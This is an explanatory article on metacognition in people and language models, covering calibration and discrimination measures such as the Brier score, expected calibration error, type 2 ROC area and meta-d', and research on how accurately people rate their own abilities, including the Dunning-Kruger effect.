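# Knowing One's Own Cognitive Strengths and Blind Spots, in People and in AI Systems

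## What it means to know one's own strengths and blind spots

Self-knowledge of ability is the information an agent has about what it does well and what it does badly. It is part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s, mostly in connection with learning and memory. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) dates interest in the subject within artificial intelligence to about 2023 and finds that researchers still disagree on what metacognition means for a machine. Both people and machines can be wrong about their own abilities.

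An engineer might have a measured IQ of 130, which is higher than roughly 98 people in 100. She finds faults in circuit designs quickly and is usually right about them, but she is much worse at predicting how her colleagues will react. When she tells one of them in front of the team that his design will overheat, she expects him to be grateful and can't understand why he avoids her for a week.

Now suppose a language model writes good code. A user asks it for a program to sort invoices, and the program works. The user then asks for the research behind a medical claim, and the model returns five references with authors, journals and page numbers. Two of the papers do not exist, and nothing in the wording distinguishes them from the other three. These examples are hypothetical, but the model's failure is familiar. Liu and colleagues cite work by Simhi and others that found falsehoods stated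 with high certainty across models and tasks.

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next word fragment based on the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Developers train it by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, first until it predicts a huge body of existing text well, then further so that it answers questions and carries out tasks. The model generates citations the same way it generates any other text, without having to look them up, so a correctly formatted citation can be a likely continuation even if the paper doesn't exist. Many current products add a search engine or a way to run code, which helps when the model uses it. The internal numbers normally stay fixed during use, so the model doesn't learn from an earlier mistake unless someone includes a record of it in the text the model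 is given.

Each of these agents has a weakness, a kind of task at which it often fails. Whether the weakness is also a blind spot depends on the agent's self-model, its stored or computed picture of its own abilities and limits. The engineer's tendency to misjudge how people take criticism is a known weakness if she would acknowledge it, and a blind spot if she would deny it or has never thought of it. Both known weaknesses and blind spots can be trivial or severe.

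Blind spots are hard to find by asking an agent about itself, because its answers only show what it believes about itself. Katyal and Fleming (2024) describe this problem with memory questionnaires in *The future of metacognition research*. Someone with a good memory and good insight will rate her memory highly, but someone with a poor memory and poor insight may do the same. Only an outside record of their successes and failures can tell them apart.

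A true admission does not always show self-knowledge. If the engineer says she is bad with people because engineers are, she may be right, but she is relying on a stereotype. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether language models do something similar. They asked models to predict how often they would, for instance, abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, and compared the predictions with measured behaviour. Even when models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of how AI systems behave and no real self-model. Most of their tests concern conduct, though. In the one that measured capability, the models differed so little in which subjects they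 found hard that there was almost nothing specific to any one model to know.

### Monitoring and control

The psychologist John Flavell set out the subject in a 1979 paper. As Katyal and Fleming retell it, the paper opens with a classroom example in which children studied some material for a while and then said they were ready. The older children were usually right, and the younger ones were usually wrong. Flavell separated metacognitive knowledge, meaning lasting beliefs about oneself and others as thinkers, from metacognitive experience, meaning the feelings that arise during a task, such as a sudden loss of confidence halfway through a physics question. The two affect each other. A student who often loses confidence in physics exams can come to believe that she has no aptitude for physics and stop choosing it.

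*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) sets out a scheme that researchers still use. It divides thinking into an object-level, which carries out tasks such as remembering a word, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object-level. The object-level has no model of the meta-level. Monitoring carries information up from the object-level and updates the model, while control carries down instructions to start, continue or stop. Nelson and Narens compare the two to a telephone handset, with monitoring as the earpiece and control as the mouthpiece. Control alone gives the meta-level no information about the object-level, so monitoring is needed as well. They also allow for monitoring without control, in a "spylike" mechanism that receives information about the system but cannot change it.

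A student learning vocabulary sets a standard for how well she must know each word, studies one, and judges how well she would recall it in the exam. She keeps studying the word until her judgment meets the standard, then moves to the next. How well this works depends on how accurate her judgment is. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment by Nelson and Leonesio in which students were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would get everything right. The students then recalled 49% of the items. One possible explanation is that an item they had just studied felt learned because it was still in short-term memory. Preliminary results fitted this explanation, because judgments made after a short delay predicted later recall better than immediate ones. Nelson and Narens also allow that motivation may have played a part, and the students had only one try at each item.

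The scheme describes where information flows, so it applies to anything that keeps a model of its own performance. "Self-awareness" can likewise mean only that an agent has accurate information about itself. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, uses the word in this sense for recognising what one knows and does not know. In one of its tests, a model is given a question and then, in a separate turn, has to say yes or no to whether it could answer that question correctly. Self-awareness in this sense neither requires nor rules out that the model has any experience.

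Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, applied the Nelson and Narens scheme to 20 language models. After each answer on five sets of questions, the model had to choose whether to keep the answer or withdraw it. Eight models withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than right ones; for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap averaged 39 percentage points. Five kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. One, DeepSeek R1, withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although almost all of them were correct. Cacioli reads the behavior of the five that kept nearly everything as consistent with monitoring that lacks control, like the spy's. That may be right, but a model with no monitoring at all would behave the same way. The groupings are also rough, because Cacioli ran each model only once and shifting the cut-offs by five points moves nine or ten of the 20 models into a different group.

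### One answer, one task, a whole profile

"Does she know what she's good at?" can be asked at several levels of generality. The most specific level is confidence in one answer, the probability an agent gives to that answer being right. A broader level is expected success on one task, such as passing an exam or getting a program to run. A still broader level is the ability profile, the pattern of strengths and weaknesses across domains. Katyal and Fleming describe a student whose confidence in a single answer influences her estimate for the whole exam, which influences her view of her academic aptitude.

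Information does not always travel smoothly up that chain, which is why the grains need separate names. Recognising emotions is a good example. Reviewing the literature, Katyal and Fleming find that people's general ratings of how well they read others' emotions are a rather poor guide to how well they do on tests, but that their confidence on single trials does predict their performance. The engineer could easily be like this, hesitating before she sends the messages that will be badly received, yet still describing herself as good with people. The pattern is similar for faces. According to *Face matching and metacognition*, people have moderate insight into their general ability to recognise faces, and their insight is still only moderate when they are asked about the specific test they are about to take. On single trials, they are on average more confident when they are right.

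Seow, Fleming and Hauser (2025), in *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory*, measured self-assessment at several levels, from single choices to general ability, in the same 327 people. Everyone did a memory task and a task of judging which of two boxes held more dots, and the software adjusted the difficulty until each person was right about 71% of the time. People with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident in their single choices and rated their memory and perception lower in general, though they did the tasks no worse. People's estimates of how many choices out of 150 they would get right, or had got right, showed no reliable link with these symptoms. A missing correlation is weak evidence that the levels really differ, but it is a reason not to measure self-assessment at one level and draw conclusions about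 another.

A person's or an AI system's profile can also include a weakness that their confidence in single answers doesn't reflect. The engineer might know from a performance review that she misreads people, and say so freely, yet feel as certain of each new prediction about a colleague as she did of the last. A language model can be in the same position if its training has taught it to warn that it may get references wrong, but it still states false references as confidently as true ones.

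A profile can also be wrong about strengths. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 language models to estimate their own accuracy in each of 20 exam subjects without seeing any of their results. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both answered 92.8% of the questions correctly. Averaged over subjects, GPT-5.5 underestimated its accuracy by about 6 percentage points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by about 68.

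Knowing one's average is not enough either. Suppose the engineer is right 95% of the time about circuits and 65% of the time about people, and says "80%" when asked about either. Her average is correct, but she doesn't know that she is weaker on people. Yin and colleagues encountered this problem when they estimated the models' profiles from unreliable feedback by simulated users. For 14 of the 18 models, a method that assigned every subject the same overall figure came closer to the true accuracies than methods that estimated accuracy subject by subject. A profile can therefore have a low error without showing any differences between subjects.

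### Making use of the knowledge

For self-knowledge to help, an agent has to know about a weakness, notice when it applies, and then act differently. If any of these steps fails, the outcome is as bad as if the agent had known nothing.

It is easy to represent a weakness when someone else supplies the facts. All 18 models in the study by Yin and colleagues could repeat their own accuracy figures perfectly when the researchers gave them the figures. Working the figures out from a history of questions and feedback was harder. Yin and colleagues treat an accurate profile of a model's abilities only as a prerequisite for studying whether the profile changes any decision.

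It is hard to notice when a known weakness applies, because the situation may not make it obvious. The engineer may believe that she misjudges reactions to criticism, yet not think of this in a meeting she sees as being about heat. A request for sources can likewise come up in the middle of a coding job. Cacioli's battery includes six trick questions designed to invite a wrong generalisation, and 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong while keeping, and betting on, every answer. Six questions are few, but they show that the cue can be completely absent. Sometimes a drop in confidence takes the place of recognition. An engineer with no general view of her social skills may still feel uneasy about one email and ask a friend to read it.

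The next step is to act on this self-knowledge. The engineer can raise the problem in private, or ask someone who reads the team better. The model can search for the paper, say that it is unsure, or abstain, meaning decline to answer because its confidence is too low. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) frame the decision as a choice between solving a problem and seeking help, and report that current models tend to attempt queries they cannot solve. Liu and colleagues add that models often fail to adjust their behaviour even when information inside them predicts failure.

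Failing to act on a doubt is not always a mistake. In another part of Cacioli's battery, models chose before each question whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the 20 at withdrawing wrong answers afterwards, answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli classes it as a model that monitors but does not regulate. That seems harsh. Under those payoffs, a hint is worth taking only when the chance of being right without it is below one half. Sonnet scored 0.91 out of a possible 1, so it would seldom have gained by taking one. Acting on every doubt also has drawbacks, as DeepSeek R1 showed by discarding correct answers. Similarly, an engineer who has every message vetted stops offending people but gets little done.

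Self-knowledge is therefore a skill that agents have to different degrees, and they can be better or worse at it than at the work itself. In Cacioli's ranking, GLM-5 came first for accuracy and ninth for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 came thirteenth for accuracy and second for telling them apart. Self-knowledge is probably not a single skill. Nelson and Narens note that even within memory, people's judgments of how easy something will be to learn, how well they have learned it, and whether they know something they can't currently recall are not closely correlated. Seow and colleagues found that people who were confident in the memory task tended to be confident in the dot task too, with a correlation of 0.65. But metacognitive efficiency, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones relative to what performance would allow, correlated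 across the tasks at only 0.11, with an interval that included zero.

The abilities being assessed can also change. Yang and colleagues point out that the same model both assesses problems and solves them, so training it to assess can change what it is able to solve. They therefore score each trained model against its abilities after training. The engineer's abilities can also change, though more slowly. If she spends a year learning to give criticism well, she will need to correct her belief that she is bad at it.

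## How self-knowledge is measured

In most studies of self-knowledge, a person or AI system answers questions and gives a percentage confidence in each answer, and a researcher marks the answers right or wrong. After enough questions, the researcher can see how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that were right.

Suppose three agents each answer 100 questions, get 70 right, and state their confidence in each answer. Agent A says 70% every time. Agent B says 95% on 60 questions and gets 57 of them right, and says 32.5% on the other 40 and gets 13 right. Agent C splits the questions into the same two groups and gets the same number right in each, but says 99% for the first group and 80% for the second.

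A and B are both calibrated, because each percentage they give equals the share of those answers that are right. C is overconfident, and badly so on the 40 hard questions. B and C show discrimination, meaning that they give higher confidence to answers that are more often right. A shows none, because its confidence is the same for every answer and so can't indicate which 30 are wrong. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that researchers often confuse calibration with discrimination. They also separate both from metacognitive efficiency, which adjusts discrimination for task performance.

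### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of answers, f is the confidence in an answer as a number between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. For the three agents it comes to:

- A: (70 × 0.30² + 30 × 0.70²) / 100 = 0.210
- B: (57 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95² + 13 × 0.675² + 27 × 0.325²) / 100 = 0.116
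- C: (57 × 0.01² + 3 × 0.99² + 13 × 0.20² + 27 × 0.80²) / 100 = 0.207

An agent can't improve its expected Brier score, where lower is better, by misstating its confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the agent states a confidence of f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The stated confidence affects only the first term, which is smallest when f equals p.

A and C score almost the same, and the reason becomes clear when the score is split into parts. Fleming and Lau give a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

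Brier score = outcome variance + calibration term − resolution

The outcome variance is the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The other two parts require grouping the answers by stated confidence. The calibration term is the average squared gap between a group's stated confidence and its share of right answers. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's share of right answers and the overall share. Both averages weight each group by its share of the answers.

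| Agent | Outcome variance | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| B | 0.210 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.116 |
| C | 0.210 | 0.091 | 0.094 | 0.207 |

C gains as much as B by sorting its questions, then loses nearly all of it by overstating its confidence. Anyone with C's record could correct this by reading "99%" as 95% and "80%" as 32.5%, which would make C's confidence levels match B's, provided that C behaves the same way on new questions. This correction can't help A, because A gives the same number for every question. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* describes the outcome variance as the score of a "base rate judge", someone who, like A, always states the overall rate.

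The outcome variance also makes it risky to compare Brier scores between agents of different ability. An agent that gets 95% of its answers right and says "95%" every time scores 0.0475, less than half of B's score, despite having no discrimination. The separate parts are more informative, but according to the paper on forecasting tournaments, an analyst must usually round the forecasts to form groups, and the resulting estimates are biased.

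### Expected calibration error

Work on language models often reports the expected calibration error, which uses the plain size of each gap where Murphy's calibration term uses its square:

Expected calibration error = Σ (nⱼ/N) × |fⱼ − cⱼ|

Here nⱼ is the number of answers in group j, fⱼ is their average confidence, and cⱼ is the share that are right. A and B both have an error of zero. C's error is 0.6 × |0.99 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.80 − 0.325| = 0.214.

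C's average confidence is 91.4%, so its overconfidence is also 21.4 percentage points. The two figures are equal because C is too confident in both groups. They differ when an agent is overconfident in some groups and underconfident in others. For example, an agent that reports 90% confidence on half its answers and gets 80% of them right, then reports 60% confidence on the rest and gets 70% right, has no overconfidence on average but a calibration error of 0.10.

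That error would disappear if the analyst put all the answers in one wide group, so the result depends on how the analyst draws the groups. Very narrow groups may hold so few answers that they show error where there is none. If an agent gives ten answers at 95% confidence, nine right is 90% and ten right is 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated agent will seem to be off by at least five points.

A low calibration error can also hide a blind spot. The engineer says "80%" about both circuits and people, but she is right 95% of the time about circuits and 65% of the time about people. If half the questions concern each subject, 80% of her answers are right overall, so her calibration error is zero. When the subjects are measured separately, her error is 0.15 in each. To find a particular weakness, an analyst has to group the answers by subject as well as by confidence.

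The agent and the analyst must also interpret the confidence percentages the same way. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) gave people questions with two possible answers and told them that "0%" meant a guess. Because a guess would be right half the time, it was unclear whether 0% confidence should count as an expected success rate of 0% or 50%. The researchers dropped their plan to subtract performance from confidence and reported only average confidence.

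### The area under the type 2 ROC curve

A measure of discrimination must not depend on how high the confidence ratings are overall. Psychologists call the task type 1 and the judging of one's own answers type 2. To draw a type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, researchers pick a confidence cut-off and treat every answer at or above it as high-confidence. The type 2 hit rate is the share of right answers that are high-confidence, and the type 2 false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that are high-confidence. Each cut-off gives one point on the curve, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical.

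With the cut-off at 95%, B has a hit rate of 57/70, or 0.81, and a false alarm rate of 3/30, or 0.10. The area under the straight lines joining this point to the bottom left and top right corners is 0.86. C has the same point and the same area, because only the order of its confidence levels matters. A has no point between the corners, so its line is the diagonal, and the area under it is 0.50.

There is another way to reach the same number. As Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, explain, the area is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With ties counting half, this is:

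Area = [pairs in which the right answer has more confidence + ½ × tied pairs] / all pairs

B has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. B gave the right answer more confidence in 57 × 27 = 1,539 of them and gave both answers the same confidence in 57 × 3 + 13 × 27 = 522. Each tie counts as half, so B scores (1,539 + 261) / 2,100 = 0.86. Every pair is a tie for A, who therefore scores 0.5.

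Because the area depends only on how the confidence ratings are ranked, it can be perfect even when the ratings are useless at face value. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who says "100%" whenever he is right and "99%" whenever he is wrong. His area is 1, but if he got 70 of 100 questions right, his Brier score would be 0.294, worse than A's.

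Some simpler measures are easier to misread. One is the share of questions on which an agent correctly says whether it knows the answer. Park and colleagues note that a model that gets 90% of its answers right can score 90% on this measure by saying "yes" every time. They instead use type 2 d′, the difference between the type 2 hit rate and false alarm rate after both are converted to positions on a bell curve. Fleming and Lau advise against type 2 d′ because it assumes that the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong ones follow bell curves of equal width, which can't be true if the evidence for the task itself follows such curves. As a result, type 2 d′ can change when an agent merely becomes more willing to say "yes". For the models they trained, Park and colleagues also report the type 2 area, which avoids this problem.

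### d′ and the effect of task performance

Discrimination also depends on how good the agent is at the task. Someone who chooses between two answers by tossing a coin will be right about half the time, but she can't tell which of her answers are right, because they are right only by chance. Her type 2 area would be 0.50 even if her insight were perfect.

Correcting for this requires a measure of task performance. Signal detection theory, a model of how people tell two kinds of thing apart, has one called d′ ("d-prime"). Suppose that after each of 200 meetings the engineer has to say whether a certain colleague was annoyed. He was annoyed in 100 of them. She says "annoyed" after 50 of those, a hit rate of 0.50, and after 16 of the other 100, a false alarm rate of 0.16. Then:

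d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1, so the engineer's d′ is about 1. A friend who says "annoyed" after 69 of the first 100 meetings and 31 of the others also has a d′ of about 1, because z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5. The two are equally good at telling the meetings apart, but the engineer needs a stronger impression before she says "annoyed".

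In the model, each meeting leaves an impression that varies in strength. The strengths for the two kinds of meeting form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. A person says "annoyed" when the impression is stronger than a threshold, the criterion c. This equals −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], so c is about 0.5 for the engineer and 0 for her friend.

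The same model can also account for confidence. The farther an impression is from the criterion, the stronger the evidence for the answer the person gave. Someone who used this evidence perfectly and had her criterion in the middle would have a type 2 area of about 0.66 if her d′ were 1 (69% right answers), 0.80 if it were 2 (84%), and 0.90 if it were 3 (93%). The area rises as the task gets easier, even though she uses the evidence perfectly in all three cases.

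Servajean and Servajean found this effect when they gave three language models three two-choice tasks, such as deciding whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the correlation between the type 2 area and d′ was 0.9. In one comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a larger area when judging whether sentences were positive or negative than Mistral-Medium-2508 had when judging whether sentences came from speech or writing, even though Mistral had the higher metacognitive efficiency. Mistral's area was smaller because it did worse at its task.

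### Meta-d′ and metacognitive efficiency

The usual correction comes from Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*. Their measure, meta-d′, is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the agent's confidence ratings. The ratio of the two gives metacognitive efficiency:

Metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

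A ratio of 1 means that confidence distinguishes correct from incorrect answers as well as the model allows. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that the agent loses 30% of the evidence available for the decision when it judges its own answer.

*Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) describes how to calculate meta-d′. The analyst first calculates d′ and c from the answers alone, then counts how often each confidence level occurs with right and wrong answers, separately for each of the two responses. A computer then searches for the ideal observer whose confidence levels would be most likely to produce those counts, keeping the criterion's relative position (c divided by d′) the same. Meta-d′ is that observer's d′.

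In a test of the procedure on 10 million simulated trials with a d′ of 2, the simulated observer answered from its impression of each stimulus but rated its confidence from a noisier copy of that impression. Meta-d′ came out at 1.07, about half of d′. However, a low meta-d′ doesn't show that an observer's confidence is based on noisier evidence. Maniscalco and Lau stress that it describes a shortfall without explaining it, and Fleming and Lau add that an observer who keeps changing what counts as "high confidence" can get the same result.

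The choice between meta-d′ and the ratio meta-d′/d′ depends on the purpose. Suppose two people both have a meta-d′ of 1, but one has a d′ of 1 and the other a d′ of 2. Their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well, but the first person is more efficient because she has less evidence to work with. A colleague deciding which of their answers to check needs meta-d′, while a psychologist studying insight would probably prefer the ratio.

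Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested the ratio and 16 other measures on data from people making simple visual judgments. Moving from the hardest to the easiest condition raised the type 2 area by 2.29 standard deviations on average, but lowered the ratio by only 0.18. Another measure, meta-d′ minus d′, overcorrected more, falling by 0.58. The ratio becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero, so Rahnev recommends tasks that people get right more than about 69% of the time.

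The ratio also needs a lot of data and still varies from day to day. Rahnev advises at least 100 trials per person, and ideally 400 for comparing people. Even with 400, the agreement between days was only 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though this comes from a single set of 70 people. Because a measure this unstable will correlate weakly with anything, the low correlation that Seow and colleagues found between people's efficiency in memory and in perception is weak evidence that the two are separate skills. Mazancieux and colleagues, who used a statistical model that allows for uncertainty in each person's score, found reliable correlations for five of six pairs of tasks.

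### Why open questions are harder to score

Meta-d′ assumes that the task has two possible answers, that the evidence follows the two bell curves, and that confidence is based on the same evidence as the answer. It also works best when the questions are about equally hard. If an agent notices a mistake just after answering, its confidence is based on evidence that its answer was not, and the ratio can exceed 1. Rahnev warns that mixing easy and hard questions can also push the ratio above 1, so a high ratio doesn't prove that the agent had extra evidence.

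Maniscalco and Lau point out that someone choosing between two answers should always think her choice is more likely right than wrong, since otherwise she would choose the other. Agent B could therefore never sensibly report 32.5% confidence on a two-choice question, because it would switch answers and be right 67.5% of the time. But on an open question, such as the year a certain bridge opened, B can easily have a best guess that is probably wrong.

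If an analyst treated B's 100 questions as two-choice anyway, and assumed B had no preference for either answer, B's d′ would be about 1.05 and its meta-d′ about 3.4. The ratio of 3.2 would suggest that B had three times as much evidence for judging its answers as for giving them. A simpler explanation is that 60 questions were easy and 40 were hard, and B could tell which were which. That is useful self-knowledge, but the ratio doesn't measure it properly.

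Servajean and Servajean describe how researchers can apply the model to open questions by relabelling the answers as "correct" or "incorrect". They add that some researchers avoid this because it may break the model's assumptions. Katyal and Fleming note that a plain correlation between confidence and correctness can be used for any task, but it mixes discrimination with overall confidence and task performance. For open questions, the type 2 area is usually the better choice, as long as the agents being compared answer the same questions with similar accuracy.

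### Measures for broad abilities

In many studies, researchers ask people to give a single rating of a whole ability, such as how good they are at reading other people, and compare it with a test score. They usually report the correlation between self-ratings and scores across a group, or the mean gap, which is the average self-rating minus the average score.

A study that reports only the correlation between people's estimated and actual scores, or only the mean gap between them, can make a group's self-knowledge look much better than it is. Suppose five people score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a test of reading emotions. If they estimate their scores at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, the correlation is a perfect 1, but each estimate is 20 points too high. If they instead estimate 70, 50, 60, 50 and 70, the mean gap is zero, but the correlation is also zero, and nobody could use the estimates to find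 the best or worst reader of emotions.

The correlation between self-ratings and scores falls when the test is unreliable. It also falls when the people in the group are very similar in ability, because small errors in their self-ratings are then enough to change their ranking. The mean gap between ratings and scores is meaningful only if both use the same units. If the engineer rates her social skills at 7 out of 10 and scores 55% on a test, the 15-point gap means little unless she meant her 7 as a prediction of 70%. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking how many questions she expects to get right, or what share of other people she expects to beat.

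Both figures can also describe one person's ability profile when calculated across domains instead of people. Suppose the engineer scores 90 on circuits, 80 on mathematics, 70 on writing and 40 on predicting feelings, and estimates these scores at 80, 70, 60 and 70. Her mean gap is zero because she underrates herself by 10 points in each of the first three domains and overrates herself by 30 in the fourth. The correlation is 0.38, low enough to suggest a problem, but only the separate gaps show that it lies in predicting feelings.

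A single rating doesn't measure discrimination within a domain. If someone asked agents A and B how many of the 100 questions they had got right, both could correctly say "70", though only B has any idea which ones. Fleming and Lau add that one rating can't show whether someone who overrates her memory is unaware of the problem or reluctant to give herself a low mark.

Asking people how well they monitor themselves doesn't solve this either. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, people who rated their monitoring more highly tended to have worse resolution on a reasoning test, and the ratings were unrelated to metacognitive efficiency.

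## How accurate people are about their own abilities

People have only a rough idea of how good they are at things. Across many kinds of skill, self-ratings and measured performance correlate at about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect.

### How people arrive at an estimate

People cannot observe their own abilities directly. If someone asks the engineer how well she predicts other people's reactions, she has to infer the answer from her general view of herself, what others have told her, how she seems to compare with her colleagues, and how easy the task usually feels.

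People's general view of their own ability affects how easy a task feels to them. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, cite experiments in which people with a low opinion of their ability found a task harder than people with a high opinion did, although both groups did equally well. How easy a test felt is therefore an imperfect guide to how it went, because the feeling depends partly on what people believed beforehand. This might explain why people judge their performance hardly any better after a test than before it. In the studies that Zell and Krizan reviewed, the average correlation between people's judgments and their actual performance was 0.29 after the test and 0.27 before it.

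General beliefs also affect what people count as evidence. Athleticism has no fixed definition, so a good swimmer who can't catch a ball may decide that swimming is the real test of it. She may also overrate her ability because people tend to remember their past performances as better than they were.

Feedback could correct these errors, but it is often missing or too kind. Zell and Krizan note that people praise others to be pleasant, and that those who receive the praise tend to take it as a sign of ability. The engineer's colleague gives her feedback of a sort by avoiding her for a week, but he doesn't tell her why.

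Comparison with others helps people judge their own ability only if they know how good the others are. *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) describes work by Engeler and Häubl, who found that people who wrongly thought they were above average had mostly overestimated themselves, while those who wrongly thought they were below average had mostly overestimated everyone else.

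Even someone who combines all this evidence sensibly will make errors in a predictable direction. Suppose a student usually scores about 70% in exams, and her impression after the latest one is that she got 40%. She knows such impressions are unreliable, so she settles on 55%, halfway between the two. A classmate with the same record has the impression that he got 100%, and by the same reasoning he settles on 85%. If both impressions were accurate, she has overestimated her score by 15 points and he has underestimated his by the same amount.

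### How well self-ratings match performance

Zell and Krizan averaged the results of 22 meta-analyses, each of which pooled many studies comparing self-ratings of ability with test scores, grades or supervisors' evaluations. The mean correlation was 0.29. All 22 correlations were positive, and all but one lay between 0.09 and 0.39.

| Domain | Meta-analyses | Correlation | Chance that the higher self-rater does better |
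|---|---|---|---|
| Language competence | 1 | 0.63 | 72% |
| Academic ability | 7 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Intelligence | 1 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Sports | 2 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Vocational skills | 6 | 0.26 | 58% |
| Medical skills | 1 | 0.22 | 57% |
| Memory | 1 | 0.15 | 55% |
| Nonverbal skills | 1 | 0.09 | 53% |

The last column converts each correlation r into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating is also the better performer. If ratings and scores both follow bell curves, this chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. For a correlation of 0.3, it is 60%, versus 50% for a coin toss.

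With a correlation of 0.3, a self-rating is a very weak guide to any one person's ability. Someone who rates her intelligence higher than 90% of people rate theirs will, on average, score only at about the 65th percentile, and she has roughly a one-in-three chance of scoring below the median. Her self-rating raises the best guess at her IQ from 100 to 106, but narrows the 95% range only from about 29 points either way to about 28. Self-ratings are more useful for groups. If a manager picked 100 people from the top half of self-raters, about 60 would score in the top half, compared with 50 if she picked at random.

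Zell and Krizan attribute the difference between language ability, at the top of the table, and nonverbal skill, at the bottom, to feedback. A language learner soon notices when nobody understands her, and she can check what a word means. People often judge from someone's eyes or voice whether he is lying, but they rarely find out whether they were right. This explanation is plausible, though the result for each domain comes from a single meta-analysis. Nonverbal skill may also be harder to test reliably, which alone would lower the correlation. Ten of the meta-analyses reported results both with and without a correction for measurement error, and the average correlation was 0.35 with it and 0.27 without.

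The accuracy of self-ratings also seems to depend on the question, the task and how performance is measured. The average correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.28 for specific abilities and 0.18 for broad ones. It was 0.32 for simple tasks and 0.20 for highly complex ones, 0.32 for familiar tasks and 0.26 for unfamiliar ones, and 0.30 when an objective test measured performance and 0.22 when another person judged it. Each comparison rests on two to eight meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. Still, the pattern suggests that "How good are you with people?" is an especially hard question to answer accurately, because it asks about a broad, complex ability that other people have to judge.

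A newer meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found a correlation of 0.32. In that analysis, accuracy depended on the kind of task and when people made their estimate, but not on characteristics of the people.

Researchers have studied self-estimates of intelligence most thoroughly. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024) combined 278 correlations between self-estimated and measured intelligence, from 115 samples totalling 36,833 people, and found an average correlation of 0.30. When the researchers repeated the analysis with many different choices of data and method, 96% of the versions gave a reliably positive correlation. People judged their numerical ability more accurately than their verbal, spatial or general ability, and students judged themselves more accurately than the general public did. This may be because students constantly get marks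 and arithmetic has clear right answers.

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* found that people judged their abilities about as accurately when asked simply how clever they were as when asked to compare themselves with others. Some researchers had expected comparison to make people more accurate, and an earlier meta-analysis had found that it did. Perhaps people compare themselves with others even when they aren't asked to, since a question like "Are you good at maths?" is hard to answer without thinking of someone who is better or worse.

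In *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* (2022), Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues asked 281 people, most of them students, to estimate their IQ before taking tests. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, estimates and scores agreed at 0.40 for numerical intelligence and 0.10 for verbal intelligence. Some of that gap arose because the verbal test was the least reliable of the three tests. Participants estimated their general IQ at 109 on average, which was not an overestimate because the group was above average.

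Other groups have less excuse for misjudging themselves. Hofer and colleagues cite surveys in which 65% of Americans said they were more intelligent than average. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, mention a survey of engineers in which 42% placed their own work in the top 5% among their peers. A correlation between self-ratings and measured ability can't reveal this kind of overestimation.

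### The Dunning-Kruger effect

An average correlation of 0.3 might arise because able people know how good they are and the rest have no idea. Kruger and Dunning (1999) proposed something close to this in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*. They gave students at Cornell University tests of humour, logical reasoning and English grammar, asked them how well they had done, and divided them into quarters by score. Students in the top quarter were fairly accurate. Those in the bottom quarter tended to think they had beaten more than 60% of the others.

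Kruger and Dunning explain this by arguing that judging a skill often requires the skill itself. To notice that a sentence is ungrammatical, a student needs the same knowledge that would have kept her from writing it. If she lacks that knowledge, she makes the mistake and also fails to see it, which Kruger and Dunning call a dual burden.

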